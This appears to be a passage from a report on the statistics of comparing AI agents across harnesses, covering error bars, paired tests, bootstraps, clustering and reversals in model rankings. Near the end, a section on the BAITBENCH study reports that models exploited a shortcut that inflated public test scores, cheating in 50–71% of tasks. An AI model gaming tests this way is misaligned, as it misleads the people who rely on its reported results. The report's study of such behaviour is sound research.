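| GPT-5 minus Claude | +5.66 | −8.00 | 13.66 |

The bottom row has the gap between the models in each harness and, on the right, the interaction: 5.66 − (−8.00) = 13.66 points. Each of the four scores comes from a single run. Kapoor and colleagues say high costs forced them to use single runs for most of their evaluations.

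### Two ways to split the headline gap

The top two places in HAL's ranking are GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude in Browser-Use, 2.33 points apart. This gap is the sum of a model term and a harness term, as explained earlier, and there are two ways to divide it:

- With SeeAct as the fixed harness for the model term, GPT-5 gains 5.66 points over Claude, and Claude loses 3.33 by moving from Browser-Use to SeeAct: 5.66 − 3.33 = 2.33.
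- With Browser-Use as the fixed harness, GPT-5 loses 8.00 points to Claude, and GPT-5 gains 10.33 by moving to SeeAct: −8.00 + 10.33 = 2.33.

Replacing Claude with GPT-5 therefore improves the score under SeeAct and lowers it under Browser-Use. Both calculations are correct, and a company should use the one for the harness closest to its own software. Averaging the two model terms puts Claude ahead by 1.17 points, even though GPT-5 ranks first.

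### How much could be chance

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the gap between two models, the simplest method adds the two squared standard errors and takes the square root. In SeeAct, that gives √(0.4233 × 0.5767/300 + 0.3667 × 0.6333/300) = 0.040, or 4.0 points. The interaction involves four scores, so its standard error combines all four. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

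| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 minus Claude in SeeAct | +5.7 | 4.0 | −2.1 to 13.5 |
| GPT-5 minus Claude in Browser-Use | −8.0 | 3.9 | −15.7 to −0.3 |
| Interaction | 13.7 | 5.6 | 2.7 to 24.6 |
| Headline gap | +2.3 | 4.0 | −5.5 to 10.2 |
| Average of the two model gaps | −1.2 | 2.8 | −6.6 to 4.3 |

The interaction is probably real, since its interval excludes zero. Claude's lead in Browser-Use is probably real too, though the evidence is borderline. GPT-5's lead in SeeAct could easily be chance. The evidence that the ranking reverses is weaker than the evidence that the harness affects the difference between the models, because a reversal requires both leads to be real.

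HAL's other results support the interaction. OpenAI's reasoning models (GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini at two settings) all scored 10 to 13 points higher in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, while all four Claude configurations scored 3 to 10 points lower. Luck in a single run would not produce such a regular pattern. Kapoor and colleagues describe the pattern as a difference between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's, but GPT-4.1 scored lower in SeeAct (30.3%) than in Browser-Use (36.3%).

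We can't tell from the four scores which model is better at web tasks in general, or why the harness matters. GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning and Claude ran without extended reasoning, but this difference probably doesn't explain the interaction. Claude at its high setting scored 36.67% in SeeAct and 39.33% in Browser-Use, which still gives an interaction of 13 points. The standard errors also assume that chance affects each task independently, so they don't cover problems that affect a whole run, such as a slow provider or changes to the websites between the two models' runs.

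They also do not cover differences in scoring. For example, Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists 97.0% for Browser Use Cloud and 93.0% for GPT-5.4, but different judges scored the two. By the formula above, the standard error of that 4-point gap is only 1.8 points, because scores near 100% vary less. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the different judges could.

### Comparing the models task by task

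The models attempted the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The calculation so far ignores this and treats the scores as if they came from different tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a comparison with exams, where a 10-point difference between two students means more if they answered the same questions than if one sat last year's paper. A paired analysis takes the shared tasks into account by calculating the difference between the models on each task.

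With one run per model, the difference on a task is +1 if only model A solves it, −1 if only model B does, and 0 otherwise. Let b be the number of tasks only A solves and c the number only B solves. Then

gap = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Both models solve 40 of the tasks, neither solves another 40, only A solves 14, and only B solves 6. A scores 54% and B scores 46%, a gap of 8 points. The paired standard error is √(20 − 64/100)/100 = 4.4 points, compared with 7.0 for the unpaired method. The 95% interval for the gap is −0.6 to 16.6 points, which includes zero, so the result suggests that A is better but is not conclusive.

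With so few disputed tasks, an exact test is safer. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 disputed tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. The test doesn't use the 80 tasks on which the models agree.

Whether GPT-5's lead in SeeAct is statistically significant depends on b and c, which can't be calculated from HAL's published totals. If the two models' successes were independent, they would have about 47 solved tasks in common, and the paired standard error would be 4.0 points, the same as before. If they had at least 81 in common (about three quarters of Claude's 110), the 95% interval would exclude zero. HAL publishes its logs, so anyone can count the overlap.

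Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers without such data. Across many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap was about as large as the standard error of one model's score. Here that would be about 2.8 points. GPT-5's lead in SeeAct would then be two standard errors and Claude's lead in Browser-Use almost three, which would make the case for a real reversal much stronger. But Wang's examples are mainly mathematics and coding benchmarks, so applying the rule to live websites is only a guess.

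### A bootstrap for the gap and the interaction

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new sets of tasks from the existing ones. For the HAL grid, it would work like this:

1. Draw 300 tasks at random from the 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For every task drawn, take all four results (two models in two harnesses).
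3. Calculate the gap in each harness and the interaction.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each quantity form its interval.

Drawing tasks separately for each model would break up the pairs and bring back the wider, unpaired interval.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, since the standard error formula gives nearly the same answer. For the interaction, one can calculate (A − B in SeeAct) − (A − B in Browser-Use) for each task, then divide the standard deviation of these values by √n, where n is the number of tasks, to get the standard error. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as precision on AssistantBench, where the number of submitted answers differs between models.

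### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

A model's score can vary with the tasks included in the benchmark and with how the model acts each time it attempts the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second source of variation.

The second kind can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 coding-agent configurations ten times on 500 software tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

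Both of those runs used a temperature of 0, which in theory removes randomness from the model's word choice. Lowering the temperature therefore does not reliably remove the need for repeated runs. It can also change what the evaluator is measuring. One model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when Bjarnason and colleagues set its temperature to 0.

Web agent studies differ in how much scores vary between runs. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports differences of 9.4 and 13.2 points between the best and worst of three runs in some of its WebArena tests. *PersonaTrail* (2026), which uses live websites, reports a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points over three runs. Each run has up to 2,524 queries, and luck on individual tasks averages out more when there are many tasks.

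Three total scores give a poor estimate of this variation. A better estimate comes from calculating the variance of each task's result between runs, averaging it over all tasks, and dividing by the number of tasks. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions.

Miller's formula shows what additional runs and tasks achieve. If each model attempts each of n tasks K times, the squared standard error of the gap is

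(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here ω² measures how much the true gap varies from task to task, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's result varies when it repeats a task. The table uses the values from one of Miller's examples, ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6 for both models. The last column gives the smallest true gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level.

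| Design | Runs per model | Standard error (points) | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 run each | 300 | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| 300 tasks, 3 runs each | 900 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| 900 tasks, 1 run each | 900 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 300 tasks, 10 runs each | 3,000 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 300 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 1.9 | 5.4 |

For the same total number of runs, adding new tasks reduces uncertainty more than repeating old ones. Running 300 tasks ten times each is only about as informative as running 900 tasks once. But writing good web tasks is slow, and when an evaluator has only 300, running each task three times instead of once reduces the standard error by almost 30%.

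Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* reports the share of tasks a web agent solved in at least one of three runs and the share it solved in all three. Two models with the same average success rate can differ widely on these measures, and someone automating purchases may care most about the share solved in all three runs.

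*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends averaging the runs of each task first, then working with the averages, which here means 300 averages of three runs each. With the values in the table, treating the 900 runs as independent results would make the standard error of the gap about 18% too small.

A bootstrap should likewise keep all runs of a task together. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design, resamples the tasks and then the runs within each task. This makes the interval slightly wider than necessary, because the task averages already include the random variation between runs. When it held its 26 tasks fixed and resampled only the runs, the 95% interval was just 0.305 to 0.326. That interval reflects only how much the agent's score would vary if it attempted the same 26 tasks again.

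Repeats are also needed to distinguish harness effects on individual tasks from luck. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, repeating a task with the same model and harness changed the outcome in about 21% of pairs. Switching from a bare harness to one made for end users changed it in about 25%. Someone with a single run in each harness might attribute all of those changes to the harness, although most of them would have occurred without the switch.

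HAL has this problem because it rarely repeated a run. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalyzed HAL's task-level data and could not separate random variation between runs from cases where a model does well on a particular task only in a particular harness. They also calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would improve how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because each benchmark covers so few harnesses. With 3,000 tasks, we could precisely measure the gap between GPT-5 and Claude in SeeAct and Browser-Use, but we would still be guessing at the gap in a third harness.

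### Tasks that share a site or template

The formulas above assume the tasks are independent, but many websites in Online-Mind2Web have two or more tasks. If Claude can't operate a shop's pop-up menu but GPT-5 can, Claude may fail every task on that site, and three such failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The evaluator can solve this by treating each group of related tasks as a unit. In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws whole websites and keeps all their tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise keeps all paraphrases of a question together. In Miller's equivalent formula, the evaluator subtracts the average gap from each task's difference, sums the results within each group, adds the squares of these sums, takes the square root and divides by n.

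In Miller's tests with Anthropic models, the correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading-comprehension benchmark but only 1.10 times as large on another. If every group has m tasks, the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the model differences on two tasks in the same group. For WorkArena L1, which has ten variants of each task type, an r of 0.3 would make this factor 3.7, so the 330 tasks would give about as much precision as 89 independent tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, which has about 2.2 tasks per site, the same correlation would increase the standard error by only about 17%.

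Grouping tasks matters for the uncertainty in the models' difference only if the gap between them repeats within a group. If a site is hard for both models, their difference there stays near zero, so pairing already accounts for the site's difficulty. WebArena has too few sites for resampling by site to work well. An evaluator can group WebArena's tasks by template instead, but the result then applies only to those sites.

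### Comparing many models at once

The ten model configurations that HAL ran in both harnesses make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce two or three "significant" differences on average.

Holm's method guards against this. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each pair (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference) and sorts them from smallest to largest. With 45 pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011, the next below 0.05/44, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that difference and all those with larger p-values count as unproven. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies either method to all pairs, so users can't correct for only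 the few they want to report.

The unpaired calculation gives a p-value of about 0.014 for the interaction between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. That would be good evidence if someone had chosen this pair in advance, but it is not significant after Holm's correction for all 45 possible interactions in HAL's grid. The largest interaction is still significant after the correction. o4-mini at its low setting gained 13.3 points from SeeAct and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 10.0, which makes an interaction of 23.3 points with a p-value below 0.0001. HAL's data are therefore convincing evidence that the harness affects some models differently, but weaker evidence that it does so for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

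Choosing the best harness for each model on the test tasks biases its score upward, as choosing the best page format does. If a model were equally good in both harnesses, the higher of its two scores on 300 tasks would overstate its ability by about 1.6 points on average.

### How many tasks a 3-point gap requires

To find the number of tasks needed for a true gap δ, Miller rearranges the formula for the standard error:

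n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. Miller's example for a 3-point gap assumes ω² = 1/9 and no variation between runs, which gives 969 independent tasks. Web agents' results vary between runs, so comparing them takes more tasks. The table adds two levels of this variation. One is the σ² = 1/6 used above, which implies that a third of repeated attempts change the outcome, and the other is the corresponding rate of about 21% from *MultiVerse*.

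| Runs per task and model | Tasks needed if 33% of repeats change the outcome | Tasks needed if 21% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,880 | 2,840 |
| 3 | 1,940 | 1,590 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 1,160 |
| Unlimited | 970 | 970 |

Under these assumptions, 300 tasks are too few to detect a 3-point gap, no matter how many times the models repeat them. If each model runs each task once, a pilot gives a more direct estimate of the number of tasks needed. That number is about 7.85 × q/δ², where q is the share of tasks that exactly one of the two models solves and δ is the gap to detect. A 3-point gap requires about 1,740 tasks if q is 20% and about 870 if q is 10%.

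The answer is very different when only a fixed list of tasks matters, such as 500 specific procedures a company wants to automate, because the only uncertainty then comes from random variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 3-point gap takes four.

Dropping tasks that both models always solve or always fail can also save money, since those tasks show no difference between the models. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. But when Ndzomga tested the method on agents from harnesses not used to select the tasks, it ranked about one pair in ten in the wrong order. Most of those pairs were probably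 close, so the method is better suited to ranking many models than to settling a 3-point gap between two.

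## Whether model rankings hold under other harnesses

Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in the SeeAct harness but lost to it in Browser-Use. Measuring how often such reversals happen requires testing more models under more harnesses. In the tests of this kind published so far, wide gaps between models have mostly remained when the harness changed, while models with similar scores have often switched order. Most of this evidence comes from coding and office work, where agents use files and commands instead of web pages, so it is only a rough guide to how rankings change on websites.

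### Grids on web tasks

Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, ran five models in three web-agent frameworks on WebArena. WALT shows the model the DOM and a screenshot, SkillWeaver shows the accessibility tree and a screenshot, and Hybrid-Agent shows the tree and the DOM. Each framework can also give the model tools, which are ready-made functions that replace a series of clicks. These are the success rates without tools, in percent, averaged over five sites:

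| Model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 | 39.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.2 | 26.0 | 19.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5 | 32.8 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3 | 23.6 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 |

The models ranked almost the same under all three frameworks, although their scores differed greatly. GPT-5 came first, Mistral fourth and GPT-5 nano last in each. Only GPT-5 mini and Grok traded places. Grok led by about 7 points in SkillWeaver and Hybrid-Agent, or roughly three standard errors, so those leads are probably real. GPT-5 mini led by 1.7 points in WALT, which could be chance, although the same swap occurred on VisualWebArena.

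Comparing scores from different frameworks would have been much more misleading. GPT-5 scored 36.5% in Hybrid-Agent, almost 10 points less than GPT-5 mini scored in WALT, but it beat GPT-5 mini whenever both used the same framework.

With tools, the models ranked in the same order on WebArena in all three frameworks, but some gaps between their scores narrowed. WALT's tools, which GPT-5 mini had written, raised GPT-5 nano's score by 4.2 points and lowered GPT-5's by 2.0. Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools mainly help models weaker than the one that wrote them. If a shared harness contains such tools, the weaker models' scores partly reflect the ability of the model that wrote the tools.

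This grid was an easy test of whether rankings hold, because three of the five models are different sizes of GPT-5 and were unlikely to change order. The task lists may differ slightly between frameworks, since WALT's percentages are consistent with 196 GitLab tasks and SkillWeaver's with 180. This would affect comparisons between frameworks more than comparisons between models in one framework.

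In other web studies, changing one part of the harness reversed some model rankings. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 switched order in *ComponentBench* when the models had to click by coordinates, and switching from accessibility trees to HTML reversed the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b. *WebPageBench* (2026), which lists 24 pairs of models and harnesses, found that the best harness depended on the model, though some models ran in only one harness.

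Scores collected from separate papers can't replace a grid of models and harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* points out that a specialized system using the small Llama 3.1 8B scores higher on WebArena than several larger models run in BrowserGym. This comparison shows that harnesses matter, but not whether the larger models would still score lower if they also ran in the specialized system.

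### Three harnesses, three winners on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared five models in three harnesses. The study was preregistered, with its hypotheses and analysis plan made public before the runs began. GAIA's questions require reading files and running code as well as web research, so the results are only partly evidence about web agents.

The first harness, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes three roles: it plans the work, carries it out and reviews the result. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without any tools, then follows it. These are the success rates in percent on the 86 harder questions (Level 2), with three attempts at each:

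| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |

Each harness has a different winner in the table, which leaves out runs that crashed because the software could not read an error code from Anthropic's servers. Claude Opus trails GPT-5.5 by 20.6 points in ReAct and leads it by 5.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater. If the crashed runs count as failures, Opus scores only 69.8% in Planner-Actor-Rater, and GPT-5.5 wins there too. Counting them penalizes Opus for a software fault, but leaving them out may remove unusually hard questions.

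ReAct also had different web tools from the other two harnesses, so its results don't isolate the effect of planning. They still help show whether a ranking carries over, since real harnesses also differ in their tools. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 2.7 points in one of the two harnesses with identical tools and trailed it by 3.8 in the other. With 86 questions, both gaps could be due to chance.

The evidence that the harness affects some models more than others is much stronger. A statistical test over both difficulty levels gave a p-value below 0.0001 no matter how Starace handled the crashes.

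Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On Level 2, the opposite happened among Anthropic's models once crashed runs were removed, and Opus had the largest spread, at 28 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and found that better models varied less between harnesses on one measure (a rank correlation of −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16). Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that harness dependence will disappear with better models.

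### Six reversals in nine comparisons

Rankings were least stable in the coding grid of Zhang and colleagues. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination of model and harness. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one added compressed context and retries after tool failures, and the full one also added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. These are the average success rates in percent:

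| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses make nine comparisons, and in six of them the two models swapped order between the two harnesses. In three of those six, the lead under one harness was 0.5 points, or one success in 200 attempts. The largest gap within any harness was 5 points, about one standard error by the unpaired formula. If the models were equally good and chance decided each order, 4.5 of the nine comparisons would reverse on average. Six reversals are therefore weak evidence that different harnesses suit different models.

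Zhang and colleagues also calculated the variance of each model's scores across the harnesses, which averaged 18.48 squared percentage points, and the variance of the models' scores within each harness, which averaged 2.37. The ratio of 7.8 mentioned earlier is the first average divided by the second.

The ratio is high partly because they picked similar models and dissimilar harnesses. Their choice of models fits their claim, which covers only models of similar ability, and they say that the ratio is not universal. But the experiment can't show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

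The ratio depends heavily on this choice. Adding a hypothetical fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness would lower the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.23, even though the harnesses and original models were unchanged. Removing the minimal harness from the actual grid would lower the ratio to about 3.3.

### Similar averages, different winners in ShellBench

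Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *ShellBench*. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. The agents work through a command line and other software interfaces, not a browser. The first version, from November 2026, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The December version covers 19 models, five harnesses and 84,600 attempts.

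Each model made 900 attempts in each harness (100 tasks, three reasoning settings and three tries), except for one combination that the team could not run properly. Across the 18 models with complete results, the harness averages ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7%, while the model averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. The gap between best and worst was typically 47.9 points among models in the same harness and 8.3 points among harnesses for the same model.

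Someone who read only the averages might conclude that any of the five harnesses would give the same ranking. The success rates of the top five models, in percent, suggest otherwise:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
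| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first in Pi and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trails it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

The harnesses' average scores stay close because some models' gains offset others' losses. The same change of harness lowers GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 9.4 points and raises Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 6.0. The choice of harness can therefore matter a great deal for a particular model, even if it barely changes the average.

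Some of these wins are too small to trust, and Koc and colleagues give no margins of error for the gaps. If scores vary between tasks as much as in Miller's example, the gap between two models on 100 tasks would have a standard error of at least 3.3 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.6-point lead in OpenClaw is therefore effectively a tie, while Fable's lead in Claude Code is more credible. Models that are far apart keep the same order in every harness. For example, GPT-6 Astra's lowest score, 55.4%, is above Claude Opus 5.5's highest, 49.3%.

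The strict scoring, which passes an attempt only if it meets every requirement, may also affect the results. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but 518 failed only because the agent had not named the files it relied on. A harness whose prompt encourages models to cite their sources could raise scores on this task without improving the models' decisions.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested eight models in both a general harness and one built for accounting. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only Grok 4.5 had a significant gain from the accounting harness, at 7.5 points. The other gains may be real but too small for the test to detect.

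### What variance shares measure

To split the variation in a grid, start with each model's average across the harnesses and each harness's average across the models. A model's effect, a, is its average minus the overall average, and a harness's effect, b, is defined the same way. What remains is the interaction, r:

score = overall average + a + b + r

The variance of all the scores is the average of a² plus the average of b² plus the average of r². Dividing each part by the total gives its variance share. In any one harness, the gap between models 1 and 2 is

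gap = (a₁ − a₂) + (r₁ − r₂)

The harness effect b cancels out, so whether a ranking holds depends on how large the interaction is compared with the gap between the models.

Applying this to the published scores gives the following shares. The last column shows the typical change in the gap between two models when both move to another harness, calculated as the root mean square over all pairs of models and harnesses.

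| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction | Typical change in a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena without tools, 5 × 3 | 56% | 42% | 2% | 5 points |
| GAIA Level 2, 5 × 3 | 75% | 13% | 13% | 18 points |
| SWE-bench Verified subset, 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% | 4 points |
| ShellBench, 18 × 5 | 94% | under 1% | 5% | 8 points |
| ShellBench, top five models only | 19% | 40% | 41% | 6 points |

The last column explains much of the apparent disagreement. The gaps between models changed least in Zhang and colleagues' coding grid, even though its ranking was the least stable. Its models were only 2.3 points apart on average within a harness, so a typical change of 4 points was enough to reverse their order. On WebArena, the gaps changed slightly more, but most models were too far apart for their order to change.

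The two ShellBench rows show why shares from one study don't apply to another. Both come from the same experiment, yet the harness share rises from under 1% to 40% when only the top five models are included. The ratio that Zhang and colleagues use rises from about 0.06 to 1.3. Koc and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule from the top five, because they picked those models using scores from the same data.

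The choice of harnesses matters just as much. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four small or medium-sized open models in their own harness and three others. On a scale from 0 to 1, their harness averaged 0.886, and the others averaged between 0.405 and 0.631. One of the others used no tools in 21 of its 72 runs. Including a harness that barely works with some models will produce a large harness share, but someone choosing between mature products may never face such a difference.

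The interaction column also includes random variation, which only repeated runs can separate from the interaction itself, as they did in Wang and colleagues' medical grid. The shares depend on the tasks and the scoring rule, so "the model explains 94%" does not necessarily hold for agents in general.

### Does a new harness change more than a rerun?

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested whether model rankings hold across harnesses by running seven models in three coding harnesses and repeating some of the runs unchanged. On 45 difficult software tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same model in the same harness. *MultiVerse* found a similar pattern in tool use.

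Four of the models also ran on a larger set of 447 easier tasks, where they finished in the same order in every harness. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, followed by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The size of the gaps varied by harness. Qwen3.8 was 8.5 points ahead of Qwen3.6 in Claude Code but only 3.5 ahead in OpenCode. Liu and Han link the smaller lead to Qwen3.8's long replies, which often hit the output limit. OpenCode does not let a model continue a reply after that.

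On the 45 difficult tasks, two models may change order between harnesses. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 tasks in each of its two runs, while HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek solved 21 and 20, while HY4 solved 26 and 24. Within each harness, the same model led in both runs, so luck within a run is a less likely explanation. But this pair was chosen from 21 because it stands out, and 45 tasks is a small sample.

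Some reported shifts are clearly larger than chance would normally produce, such as the 38-point shift between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully match model settings, tools and budgets. The rankings therefore differed between complete setups, but the results don't show which part of the setups was responsible.

A total score can also hide how reliably a model works across harnesses. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), Qwen3-Coder solved 79 coding tasks in at least one of six harnesses, and GLM-4.7-F solved 62. But GLM solved 15 tasks in all six harnesses, compared with 5 for Qwen. Qwen may be the better choice for someone who can try several harnesses on each task, and GLM for someone who doesn't know which harness the model will run in.

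### When the average combines opposite effects

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models do better in their makers' own coding harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both also ran in the neutral harness deepagents. Each model-harness pair attempted the same 80 private tasks twice.

On average, the native harnesses made almost no difference. Claude scored 1.25 points lower in its native harness than in deepagents (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in its own (−4.4 to 6.9). Both intervals include useful advantages for either harness, so these small differences don't prove that the harnesses are equally good.

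Claude's average combined two opposite effects. On 61 tasks from real software projects, its native harness was 9.0 points worse than deepagents. On 19 programming-contest problems, it was 23.7 points better. Weighted by the number of tasks, these produce the overall figure:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25

The result therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If half the tasks came from contests and the two effects stayed the same, Claude's native harness would be about 7 points better overall. A test of whether the effect differs by task type gave p = 0.003, but Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data and treats the difference as a pattern that needs a new test.

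The harness also changed which model ranked first, but only on the software projects. There, GPT-5.5 led Claude by 4.1 points when each ran in its native harness (41.8% to 37.7%), but Claude led by 6.5 points when both ran in deepagents (46.7% to 40.2%). GPT-5.5 led on the contest problems in both designs. A web benchmark that averages results across shopping, forum posts and map searches could hide similar differences between sites.

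The rule for scoring late runs also affects the comparison between harnesses. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and scored whatever code the agent had written by then. Claude reached this limit in 32 of 160 runs in deepagents, and 11 of the 32 had already produced a correct solution. If late runs had counted as failures, Claude's score in deepagents would have fallen from 50.0% to about 43%, almost 6 points below its score in its native harness.

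Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) did a smaller check of native harnesses in *BAITBENCH*, but measured cheating instead of success. Their machine-learning tasks contain a shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 ran in Codex. The team then reran some tasks with both models in OpenCode. Claude's cheating rate fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 50.9% to 58.0%.

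Prasad and colleagues found no significant effect of the harness on either model and concluded that the harness doesn't explain the differences between models. Claude cheated more often in both designs, but the gap shrank from 20.2 points to 9.0, and testing each model separately doesn't show whether that change was due to chance. The rerun is therefore better evidence for the order of the two models than for the size of the gap.

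### Scores near the ceiling

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that the models' scores bunch together near the maximum. Suppose model A's odds of success are twice model B's on every kind of task. On tasks where B succeeds 50% of the time, A succeeds 67% of the time, a gap of 17 points. On tasks where B succeeds 98% of the time, A succeeds 99% of the time, and a benchmark of a few dozen tasks could not detect that one-point gap.

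In December 2026, Artificial Analysis tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. All the models used the same browser tools and saw only screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%.

Two tasks that involve following a drawn line accounted for most of the points these models lost. On the other 50 tasks, all four scored between 99.5% and 100%, so their order mainly reflects how well they traced lines in two documents. The company tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. The models still differed clearly in cost, averaging $0.17 per attempt for Terra and $2.90 for Opus.

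These scores are good evidence that the four models can do ordinary office work in a browser, but not that they would also tie on harder work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 98% here, but in ShellBench, at the highest reasoning setting tested for each, Astra scored 64.3% and Opus 52.9%. This shows that models that tie near 100% on one benchmark can differ widely on another. It doesn't show that Astra is the better web agent, because ShellBench doesn't use a browser.

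Perfect scores can also hide the effect of a harness. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both of Arjmandi's harnesses, so neither could score higher than the other. In Starace's study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini answered all the Level 2 questions with attached documents correctly in ReAct, so planning could not improve their scores on them.

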